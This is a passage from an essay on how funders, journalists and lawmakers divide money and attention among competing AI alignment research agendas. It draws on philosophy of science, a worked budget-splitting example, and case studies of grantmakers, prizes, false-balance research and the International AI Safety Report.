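Lakatos insisted that a degenerating programme can recover, and one of his own examples later did. In the 1970s his student Peter Urbach, with his encouragement, examined explanations for group differences in IQ scores. Urbach concluded that the programme based on environment was degenerating compared with the one based on heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain this, because the generations were genetically alike, and the programme based on environment took the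 lead.

Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend saw a dilemma here. If funders withdraw money from every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, but if the verdict has no consequences, the test seems to have no purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos answered that philosophers should appraise programmes, not tell scientists or grant-givers what to do. Yet he did give advice in a 1971 essay. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he wrote that people may rationally stick to a degenerating programme as long as they do not deny its record, but that journals should reject their papers, and "research foundations, too, should refuse money".

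The dilemma is less severe for a donor, who can reduce a grant without ending it. Suppose ten agendas with equal budgets have poor records, one of them will recover, and nobody can tell which. Funding each at a tenth of its budget costs as much as funding one in full, and keeps all ten going. A poor record therefore justifies reducing a grant well before it justifies ending it. New agendas deserve more patience, since Lakatos thought a programme might need decades before its predictions began to succeed. Alignment researchers may not have that long, which is a reason to set earlier dates for checking progress.

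How far a donor can cut an agenda's funding depends on the work involved. Theorists need little beyond salaries, so a few people could keep agent foundations going, and AI systems that can prove difficult theorems may speed up the mathematics. These systems will help less if the hard part is choosing the right definitions, because a proof-checker cannot check whether a definition of "agent" captures what people care about. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and a tenth of the budget might be too little to build new ones for a large model. But Smith and colleagues pointed out that the test their autoencoders failed can also measure future progress, so a donor could pay someone to rerun it whenever a better design appears.

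## How funders have divided money among agendas

A donor who can reduce a grant without ending it can also fund two rival agendas at once, without deciding which is right. Splitting the money can be the best choice even for a donor who knows which agenda is more promising.

### The case for funding rivals

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued for dividing scientists among competing methods in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined scientists trying to discover the structure of a molecule by two methods, one more promising than the other. Each scientist who joins the better method raises its chance of success, but usually by less than the one before. Eventually the next scientist would add more by trying the other method. The community should therefore have people working on both, even if everyone agrees which is better.

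Kitcher pointed out that if scientists each chose the most promising method, they would all choose the same one. Ambition helps spread them out, because somebody who chooses an unpopular method has fewer rivals for the credit if it works. Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and Strevens argued that this custom divides researchers between rival programmes better than other ways of sharing the rewards would.

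In alignment, credit probably has less influence on how researchers divide themselves among agendas. Nobody can yet confirm who has found a way to control a superintelligent system, and researchers need salaries in the meantime. Their choices depend largely on what AI companies and a few foundations will pay for.

### A budget of 20 million

Suppose a funder has 20 million pounds to divide between two agendas. Agenda A has a 30 per cent chance of being workable and B has a 10 per cent chance. If an agenda is workable, x million pounds gives it a probability of success of 1 − e^(−0.1x), so the first 10 million gives it a 63 per cent chance and the next 10 million raises this only to 86 per cent. Before anyone knows whether an agenda is workable, its chance of success is therefore q(1 − e^(−0.1x)), where q is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B.

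If each agenda gets 10 million, A succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.632, or 19.0 per cent, and B with probability 6.3 per cent. The chance that both fail is 0.810 × 0.937, or 75.9 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 24.1 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

| To A (£m) | To B (£m) | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 25.9% |
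| 16.7 | 3.3 | 26.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 24.1% |
| 3.3 | 16.7 | 15.8% |
| 0 | 20 | 8.6% |

The best split gives most of the money to A, but it does only slightly better than giving A everything. An even split does 2.4 percentage points worse than the best one. If the funder ranks the agendas backwards and divides the money optimally for that ranking, the result is 10.7 points worse.

A novice funder who has studied the usual signs will have some idea which agenda is better, but won't be certain. Suppose the funder knows that one agenda has a 30 per cent chance of success and the other 10 per cent, but isn't sure which is which. The next table shows the best split of money for different levels of confidence in the ranking.

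| Confidence in the ranking | Best split, favourite first (£m) | Chance of success | Chance if the favourite gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 and 10 | 24.1% | 17.3% |
| 60% | 11.2 and 8.8 | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| 75% | 13.0 and 7.0 | 24.6% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 15.1 and 4.9 | 25.6% | 24.2% |
| 100% | 16.7 and 3.3 | 26.5% | 25.9% |

An even split gives 24.1 per cent in every row. A judge's verdict in the debates by Carro and colleagues had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A funder who starts with no opinion and then gets evidence of that strength is 58 per cent confident in the favourite. The best split is then close to even and gains about a tenth of a percentage point over an even split, while giving everything to the favourite would lose more than five points. Until a funder is about 90 per cent confident, an even split beats backing the favourite alone.

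### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that the agendas succeed or fail independently, which is often false. An interpretability tool and a method for reading a model's written reasoning could both fail because models learned to hide what they were doing, so funding the second would be poor insurance against the failure of the first. Better training and proofs of safety probably share fewer causes of failure.

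The case for an even split also assumes diminishing returns from the first pound. But if neither agenda could achieve anything with less than £12 million, and an even split gave each less than that, the whole budget would be wasted. Training large models may require a minimum investment like this, while a mathematician needs only a salary to start work.

Finally, the example assumes that neither agenda can do harm. In the even split, the 10 million spent on B raises the chance of success by about five percentage points. A 5 per cent chance that the same spending causes equally serious damage, for instance by making AI systems more capable before anyone can control them, would cancel that gain. People who fear that an agenda could do such damage will not accept a small grant to it as a reasonable compromise.

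A small donor should apply the argument to the whole field's money. In the example, the first 13.5 million should all go to A, and anything beyond that should be split equally between A and B. If other funders have already given 16.7 million to A and nothing to B, giving another million to B raises the chance of success by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for giving it to A. A donor with one million pounds could therefore reasonably give all of it to B, the less promising agenda.

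AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches, gives a calculation that supports funding as many agendas as possible. If there are 100 neglected approaches and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being crucial, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99 per cent.

The 63 per cent figure is only the chance that the list contains a crucial approach. A funder still has to pay for the work. If £20 million is divided equally among the 100 approaches, each gets £200,000. Under the formula used for A and B, that gives a workable approach only a 2 per cent chance of success, so the funder's chance of any success is about 2 per cent. This is still better than the 0.9 per cent chance from putting everything into one of the 100. But £200,000 may not pay for a team, and the 1 per cent chance that any given approach is crucial is a guess.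 If the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the chance that the list contains a crucial approach falls to about 10 per cent.

### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving has more influence on how charitable money is divided than all the other foundations. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest based partly on guesswork, forecasts that Coefficient Giving will donate $1 billion in 2026, more than half the total for all the funders listed. The next largest are Longview Philanthropy ($350 million), which mainly advises rich donors, and the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million).

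In 2025, the foundation then called Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including control evaluations, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, and practical uses of interpretability. Proposals in three other areas would face a high bar: new kinds of transparent model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Formal verification was not on the list, although applicants could propose work in unlisted areas.

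Applicants first sent 300 words. Those invited to continue then sent a plan and a budget, and a short video call was usually enough for the staff to decide on a small grant. The staff had consulted technical advisers when choosing the research areas, and Open Philanthropy said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important ones.

That policy makes sense for each grant, because evaluators make fewer mistakes about work they understand, but it makes less sense for the field if the largest funder's evaluators all know the same things. The foundation wrote that many existing techniques would probably stop working once AI became far more capable than people, and that fixing this seemed to need fundamental research. Yet it set the high bar for some of the research aimed most directly at that problem. It may have expected many weak proposals,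 or doubted that its staff could recognise a good one. A smaller donor who can judge such work, or knows someone who can, has a reason to consider that research first.

The foundation has since moved towards larger and faster grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is four times the budget of the 2025 call. Resolution is a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Redwood Research, which developed AI control, is to get more than $70 million over two years.

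A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety just 12 days after first talking to him. Tsimerman, the institute's founder, has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Coefficient Giving justifies the Redwood grant by citing the group's record of starting important agendas, and says it funds teams generously when it believes in them. A record of starting agendas is better evidence than a famous name, though it shows that other researchers took up the ideas, not that the ideas will make AI safe. The quick approvals let the person who knows most about a proposal decide, but they also leave out people who might have noticed a mistake. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, pooling separate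 answers made judges much more accurate. For a $10 million grant, a few independent written opinions would cost very little and need not take longer than 12 days.

### Several judges and one funder

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, divides his money through a system that keeps disagreements between his advisers visible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how 12 recommenders advised him on $34.33 million of grants. Six were on the main track, three on a track for work that supports freedom, and three on a track for fairness.

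Each recommender states how much good additional money would do at each applicant. A recommender might, for example, value an organisation's first $100,000 highly and its next $500,000 hardly at all. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their figures. Tallinn similarly states how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct more of his money. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The software also creates an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's figures.

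The table shows where some of the grants came from, with amounts in thousands of dollars. FAR AI is a technical research group, Principles of Intelligence brings scientists from other fields into AI safety, and CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's theoretical programme.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| Principles of Intelligence | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 |
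| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 |
| CORAL | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 |

The average recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. An organisation could therefore get a large grant because a few recommenders thought it excellent, even if the others gave it nothing. This system suits research in which one success can make up for many failures, and it helps agendas that divide experts, as verifiable architectures did in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. But it also lets a few enthusiasts direct a lot of money to a bad idea.

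The figures measure disagreement only roughly. A recommender may give an applicant nothing because another track has already given it enough. Two of the main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so the small sum from that track may reflect their conflict of interest rather than a low opinion of the institute. MIRI had also turned mainly to policy and public communication by then, so its grant is weak evidence of support for agent foundations.

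The freedom track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The six on the main track directed $14.97 million. The outcome clearly depends on who sits on such a panel and how far the funder trusts each of them. A novice who copied the system would still have to decide how far to trust each adviser, which is Goldman's problem again. But the novice would not have to choose a single adviser, and could let those whose earlier recommendations had turned out well direct more money next time.

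Many recipients took part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too. MIRI took $1.39 million of its $1.61 million this way. Matching makes organisations less dependent on one donor, but it rewards good fundraisers, and popularity with donors is a poor sign that research will work.

### Sixty projects from one competition

The British government used a more conventional method in its Alignment Project, a fund it runs with other governments, charities and companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and kept 101. It helped these applicants improve their plans, including their explanations of how the work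 would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

The funding totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The first stage removed about seven in eight applications, and the second removed four in ten of those left. This is a reasonable use of reviewers, because they are better at finding weak proposals than at ranking good ones.

The winning projects are very different. LawZero is developing Bengio's Scientist AI. A group of economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and what such systems should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method meant to make the resulting model easier to predict. These projects could fail for different reasons, so the fund is closer to the independence assumed in the worked example than a fund that backed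 60 interpretability projects would be.

Money and advice came from parties with an interest in the result. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Bengio and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter among the project's advisers. Before treating LawZero's grant as an independent endorsement, another donor should find out whether Bengio had any part in the decision.

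Researchers also need to know whether the money will continue. The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* later stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Short grants can bring an economist into alignment for a year or two, but are less likely to persuade one to build a career there.

### A public bet on proofs

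ARIA, by contrast, committed £59 million to a single agenda, mathematical guarantees of safety, through its Safeguarded AI programme. That is more than twice what the Alignment Project spread over 60 projects. ARIA gives individual programme directors wide discretion, and David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, was a leading advocate of the agenda.

The largest single grant was to be £18 million for machine learning. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. One organisation would then receive all the money, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025). Anyone could apply by 1 October 2025.

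ARIA never awarded the grant. When applications were about to close, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. In an interview with ARIA, he recalled the chief technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple wanted to stop because every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce.

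This is good evidence for cancelling a grant because it concerns what would happen without the money. An agenda can be right about what is needed and still be a bad use of a donor's next million if somebody else is about to pay for it. Dalrymple was also comparing events with his own expectations, which took no special skill once METR had published its figures. Because of the delay, several teams had spent months on proposals for a grant that no longer existed.

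The £18 million went to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs on a large scale. Ammann took over as director, Dalrymple became an adviser, and contracts for the existing work on tools stayed the same. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims first at cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software, including some on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers.

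Secure software is worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives, and outsiders can check whether attackers get in. The new promise is better than the old one by Lakatos's test, because it can fail soon. But someone who supported the original programme to keep powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers now has a programme that makes firewalls and critical infrastructure harder to attack instead. Funders have to trust a programme director's later decisions as well as the founding document.

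ARIA's funding was large for guaranteed safety but small for the field as a whole, since far more people work on training methods. If AI companies have already provided the first 13.5 million in the worked example, a government that puts a whole programme into the neglected agenda may improve the overall division of money among agendas.

### A donor who could not tell

Most donors have no evaluators or programme directors. In November 2024, one private donor wrote online that he had no expertise in AI and did not know which kinds of alignment research were promising, and that the experts could not agree either. He decided to fund AI policy work instead, because he thought he was qualified to judge policy organisations.

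He also thought that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time. His median guesses were that solving the problem would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He reasoned that a donation to research, like a vote, matters only if it tips the result, and the gap between the two figures made that improbable. He still gave research some chance because he was very uncertain about both figures. In a rough model, a dollar for policy was worth about three times as much as a dollar for research, but research came out ahead if people had a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government help.

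He was careful to admit that he had chosen policy before building the model. But the $100 billion is an estimate of how hard alignment is, the sort of technical question he had said he could not answer. The model also assumes that research pays off only when spending reaches the full cost of a solution. If partial progress prevents some accidents, as in agendas that aim to make the next few years' systems safer, a donation can help even if total spending never reaches that amount.

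Donors who fund what they can judge are taking the same approach as Open Philanthropy's evaluators, and it has the same weakness. A donor who understands policy will fund policy, and one who understands statistics will fund evaluations, whether or not the next pound would do most good there. Such a donor could at least put part of the money into a fund run by specialists, and choose the fund by how it makes decisions.

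### Does public money follow the median researcher?

Some people in alignment think money from funders who do not understand the field could be worse than no money. One researcher argued in an online discussion that politicians would either fund projects for political reasons or defer to whoever counted as an expert. The researcher also argued that the ideas that spread in a field are the ones its typical researcher finds convincing, and that the typical researcher may be unable to recognise good work. The researcher gave the example of psychology, where the best psychologists knew enough statistics to see through weak studies but most did not, so studies that later failed to replicate became famous.

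A large increase in funding would make this worse by attracting people whose projects concerned alignment only in name. They would soon outnumber the others, review one another's grants and set the standards for newcomers. Cancer research can make progress despite much waste because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no equivalent. The researcher also worried that public money would speed up AI development itself.

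Critics replied that private funders are not obviously better. One, who had talked to funders, thought that most grant decisions in AI safety already rested on superficial signs, since grantmakers seldom study the technical details. Critics also cited French mathematics, where the state pays for many permanent posts. France had won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, only two fewer than the United States. Machine learning also gets a lot of public money and makes rapid progress.

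These examples are weaker than they look, because a mathematician can check a proof and a machine-learning researcher can measure a score. Alignment researchers can make similar checks on some questions, but they can't check whether a valid theorem or a good score has anything to do with keeping a superintelligent system under control. Public funders might therefore do reasonably well at funding interpretability tools and badly at funding theory. If the field grew mostly where progress is easy to measure, it could neglect the greatest dangers.

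British funding is evidence against the stronger claim that public money has to follow the typical expert. Formal verification ranked low in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, yet the government paid for a large programme built around it. The government gave one person the authority to choose, so the decision depended on an advocate's judgement rather than the typical expert's. The Alignment Project used panels of experts but still funded economists and physicists from outside the field. The pessimist could answer that these are the very projects that will turn out to have little to do with alignment. The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell.

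In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, so a funder who knows nothing should probably use it to estimate how fast AI will improve. But following the median works badly as a rule for choosing research, because every funder who does so supports the same work, and the tenth funder adds much less than the first.

### Drawing lots

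Some funders remove the weak applications and then choose among the rest at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013 for a scheme that supports unconventional medical research. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have since tried versions of it. A lottery spares reviewers from ranking proposals they cannot rank reliably, and it prevents a famous name from helping an applicant after the first stage.

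A lottery is a poor way to choose between two whole agendas if the funder could split the money. In the worked example, giving all 20 million to the winner of a coin toss leads to success 17.3 per cent of the time, compared with 24.1 per cent for an even split. Lotteries are more useful when there are many applicants and each project needs a minimum sum, as with the 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist.

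The draw also reproduces the mix of proposals entered. If 80 of 100 acceptable proposals concern training and evaluations, about 80 per cent of the winners will too. A funder who wants to spread the risk should first set a budget for each agenda, then draw lots within each one. The funder must still decide how big each budget should be.

A lottery also lets funders measure the effect of their grants. Normally nobody can tell whether a successful team succeeded because of its grant, since the funder chose it for being promising. When chance decides, the winners and losers are alike on average, so a funder can compare what the two groups have done three years later. With only 60 grants the comparison would be rough, but several foundations could combine their results.

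### Paying for results

A funder can also wait and pay whoever succeeds. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Astronomers favoured measuring the moon's position against the stars, while the clockmaker John Harrison tried to build a clock that kept time on a rolling ship. Members of Parliament did not have to know which would work, because the law required a method to give the longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies.

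Harrison's watch passed its trial on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. The prize board, which included astronomers, then asked for proof that other people could make such watches. It paid him £10,000 in 1765, and he got most of the rest only after Parliament intervened in 1773. The condition was reasonable, since a navy needs more than one watch, but it would have caused less trouble if the rules had stated it clearly at the start. Astronomers completed the lunar method in the same decade, and sailors used both methods for many years.

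Alignment prizes have mostly rewarded ideas. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, then led by Paul Christiano, offered money for ways to make an AI system report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, although no proposal solved the problem. AE Studio planned small prizes for neglected approaches, with experts reviewing the entries. Contests like these are a cheap way for funders to find people they would otherwise never have heard of, but non-experts still need someone with technical knowledge to decide which ideas are good.

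A prize for a result that outsiders can observe would avoid this, as the longitude prize nearly did. A donor could offer £200,000 to the first team whose tool finds nine out of ten hidden goals that independent researchers planted in a set of models. Interpretability researchers, evaluators and people with no agenda could all compete, and the donor would not have to guess who was most likely to win. But winning would show only that the tool finds the kind of goals that people plant. It is hard to think of any test that a donor could apply to agent foundations.

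Most researchers also cannot work for years in the hope of winning a prize, so a large prize mainly attracts companies and people who already have salaries. Paying in stages reduces this problem. In ARIA's current programme, Ammann invites teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles, after which separate testers try to break it. ARIA reviews new applications every quarter and may fund none.

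## How reporters and lawmakers handle experts who disagree

A reporter who cannot tell which of two agendas is better can quote each side once, much as a funder can split money between them, but readers may then assume that experts are evenly divided when they are not. Lawmakers can get the same false impression from the witnesses they invite.

### Whom reporters quote

*How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Jon Kåre Time, 2025) cites a 2013 study of news in nine countries, in which experts made up 26 per cent of the sources online, 19 per cent in print and 10 per cent on television. Reporters often cannot check what experts tell them, but they can still publish a claim by quoting it. When a newspaper quotes a professor who says that proofs can make AI safe, the professor has to defend the claim, not the newspaper. Time also describes the work of the media scholar Matt Carlson,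 who argues that quotations serve as a form of evidence and spare reporters from deciding who is right.

A lot therefore depends on whom the reporter calls. According to Time, reporters informally rank sources, with university researchers at the top and think tanks and campaign groups lower down. They also favour people who are available at short notice, have clear opinions, or have already been quoted by other reporters. These habits don't select for accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who checked thousands of expert predictions, found that the more famous experts were less accurate. He thinks the press prefers people who apply one big idea to everything, because they tell simple stories and express few doubts.

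The usual ranking of experts works badly for alignment, because much of the research happens at companies and at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. A professor may also comment on something they have never studied. Time cites a Danish study of three newspapers in which independent researchers almost never referred to their own findings.

A university post also doesn't guarantee independence from industry. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The ten most mentioned people in each country received at least 70 per cent of the mentions, and more than half of the 300 had never been mentioned. The 16 per cent with industry ties received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent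 of the academic citations. It found no significant relationship between how often academics cited a researcher and how often the news mentioned them.

Companies may get this attention because they have large press offices, or because they hire academics who are already well known. Some reporters also admitted reusing quotations from other articles, so a researcher who appears in one story tends to appear in more. These figures predate ChatGPT, but the imbalance may have lasted. Lüders, Promies and colleagues write that technology entrepreneurs appear to have recently promoted their visions of AI more successfully than others have, and that several scholars blame this on economically biased news coverage.

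Agendas that companies pursue, especially training, probably have an advantage in news coverage that is unrelated to their merits. Also, ten articles that quote the same researcher are not ten separate endorsements.

### Rules of thumb from science reporters

Time reviews Goldman's signs and Anderson's criteria and concludes that none of them works well unless the reporter also learns something about the subject. But reporters have an advantage over most novices, because experts will usually talk to them. Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for the journal *Science*, keeps interviewing people until he stops hearing anything new. He cannot tell which of ten virologists is best, but he can find ten whom their colleagues respect and ask what they think of something one of them has said. He also checks what each person works on. Many prominent virologists who commented on COVID-19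 came from HIV research, so they were not always the best people to ask about a coronavirus.

Kupferschmidt's method could mislead a reporter who covers alignment. After four calls to people at the same company, the reporter might stop hearing anything new only because colleagues have discussed the subject with one another. The reporter would be safer to keep calling until people from several rival agendas have nothing to add.

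Reporters also need to know whether a dispute is still going on. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, refused to provide the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, citing scientific papers that called it dangerous. The sociologist Harry Collins told Time that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most of these papers were out of date and that very few scientists still held this view. Similarly, in alignment, praise from 2023 for sparse autoencoders does not show what interpretability researchers think of them now.

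Vanessa Schipani, a philosopher and former fact-checker, suggests questions that require little technical knowledge. A reporter can ask why an expert prefers one explanation to its rivals, what evidence would change the expert's mind, and whether anyone is looking for that evidence. Schipani thinks people can reasonably be less trusting of a scientist who has no answer. If two alignment teams answer, the reporter can print what each would count as failure, and readers can later check whether it happened.

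### What two opposing quotations do to readers

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether a pair of opposing quotations misleads people even when they know how many experts are on each side. In one experiment, 393 people each saw one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of leading economists on a panel who agreed and disagreed with it.

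| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work | 38% | 27% | 36% |

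Some participants also read comments from two economists, one who agreed and one who disagreed. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, these participants saw less agreement among the economists than participants who had seen only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the two questions that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

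Koehler found a similar but small effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film and guessed its overall score. In the version with the largest effect, people who saw only the counts gave good and mediocre films scores that were 35 points apart on average. The gap was 30.5 points among people who also read and rated the most positive and most negative reviews. In two versions without the rating task, reading the reviews shrank the gap by about a point or less. Real articles may have a larger effect, because a vivid quotation attracts more attention than a percentage.

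Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian argument made people think experts agreed less, even when they also read the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But the effect disappeared if they then read a statement about which side the weight of evidence supported, and some people's belief in the consensus grew stronger.

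The two results are compatible. Koehler found that numbers had less effect on people who also saw quotations than on people who saw only the numbers. Imundo and Rapp's result suggests that enough of the effect can remain to correct a false impression. A reporter who has to quote a dissenter on a settled question should therefore say how few experts agree with the dissenter, though leaving out the quotation would probably inform readers better.

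### Reporting a field without a consensus

Anderson wants reporters to stop balancing the two sides when scientists overwhelmingly agree, and to state the facts before mentioning anyone who denies them. This is good advice for climate change, where about 97 per cent of climate scientists accept that humans are the cause. But no alignment agenda has such a majority, and a reporter who quoted only one side would make it look as if one did. Alignment is closer to the questions in Koehler's work on which experts were divided, and on those questions a pair of opposing comments did little harm.

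Reporters may find it harder to tell readers how many experts favour each side. Only 11 people rated formal verification in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and the number of people working on each agenda does not measure opinion. A reporter may have to say that the number is unknown.

Consider an invented sentence from a news story:

> Scientists say mathematical proofs are the only way to make AI safe, although some AI companies disagree.

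"Scientists" makes this sound like the view of the whole field. The other side appears only as companies with something to sell, and readers don't learn what the disagreement is about. A better version would be:

Some researchers want AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Others, many of them at AI companies, think better training is more promising. Both groups agree that a proof covers only what its mathematical model describes, but they disagree about how much of the real world such a model can capture.

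The new sentence is longer, but it separates what the two sides agree on from what they dispute. Reporters should not use this form for every claim, though. If a company claimed that a proof about its software also protected against broken sensors, specialists on both sides would reject the claim, so the reporter should begin by saying that the proof does not cover the sensors.

Some reporters worry that describing disagreement makes people distrust science, and Schipani cites research suggesting that it can. Schipani argues that people would be less alarmed if they expected scientists to disagree about questions that affect policy. Politicians often need advice before the evidence is complete, and scientists then have to decide how much evidence is enough. Someone who mainly fears a toxic pesticide will accept weaker evidence for a ban than someone who mainly fears losing a useful product.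 Time points out that whether Schipani's approach would preserve trust is an empirical question. Even if that approach reduces trust somewhat, a reporter can hardly leave the disagreement out of a story about alignment agendas, because it is the subject of the story.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have tried to give lawmakers a shared account of the science. Bengio, Clare and more than 30 colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series that began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the United States' closest allies, nominated people to an advisory panel. Other reviewers came from civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers had full discretion over the text and decided which of the reviewers'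 comments to use.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that its contributors "differ on some points", and a disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one of them, including the chair. The summary describes disagreements without saying who is on which side. For example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The summary also presents four scenarios for the future of AI, from stagnation to faster progress. The senior advisers include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, but a lawmaker cannot tell from the summary where these two disagree.

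The report makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for so many governments to support it, and it also limits the influence of Bengio, who chairs the report and leads LawZero, which has its own alignment agenda. But lawmakers still face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. The report does favour combining several safeguards, which is sensible if they fail for different reasons, but this doesn't help lawmakers decide which one deserves more research.

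An annual report also goes out of date quickly. This one appeared in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. It said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a person just over three hours, with 80 per cent reliability. A lawmaker who wants to know what current models can do needs a more recent source, though the report's descriptions of expert disagreements may stay useful for longer.

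### Hearings and panels

Lawmakers can also question experts directly. In the US Congress, the majority party on a committee chooses most of the witnesses for a hearing, and the minority can usually invite at least one. The mix of witnesses therefore depends more on politics than on what experts think. In July 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all of whom were worried about advanced AI. LeCun, who dismisses the danger, spoke to a different Senate committee that September. Senators who attended only the July hearing could have formed a quite different idea of what leading researchers believe from those who attended only the September one.

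Hearings are quick and public, and members can press a witness who avoids a question. But each witness usually gets only a few minutes, and two witnesses with opposing views can have the same effect as Koehler's paired comments. A committee could get better evidence by sending every witness the same written questions beforehand, including what result in the next two years would change their mind.

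An expert panel has months to examine a question, and if it must publish dissents, members who disagree do not have to accept vague wording that everyone can sign. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger, and he published his own observations as an appendix to its report. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

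Readers could later check these figures, which they could not have done with a statement that opinions on the risk varied. The shuttles flew 110 more times and NASA lost one, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights was about 67 per cent by the engineers' estimate and about 0.1 per cent by the managers'. That is a likelihood ratio of about 600 in favour of the engineers' estimate, even though NASA had made the shuttle safer after 1986.

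A lawmaker who cannot judge experts may still choose the panel badly. Publishing dissents can also create false balance if reporters give one dissenter as much space as the other 11 members. The panel should publish how many members hold each view, before they first meet and again at the end. For a dispute about alignment agendas, a panel like this would be more informative than a hearing, provided it included people from the rival agendas and finished before the technology had changed too much.

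### Rules that do not choose an agenda

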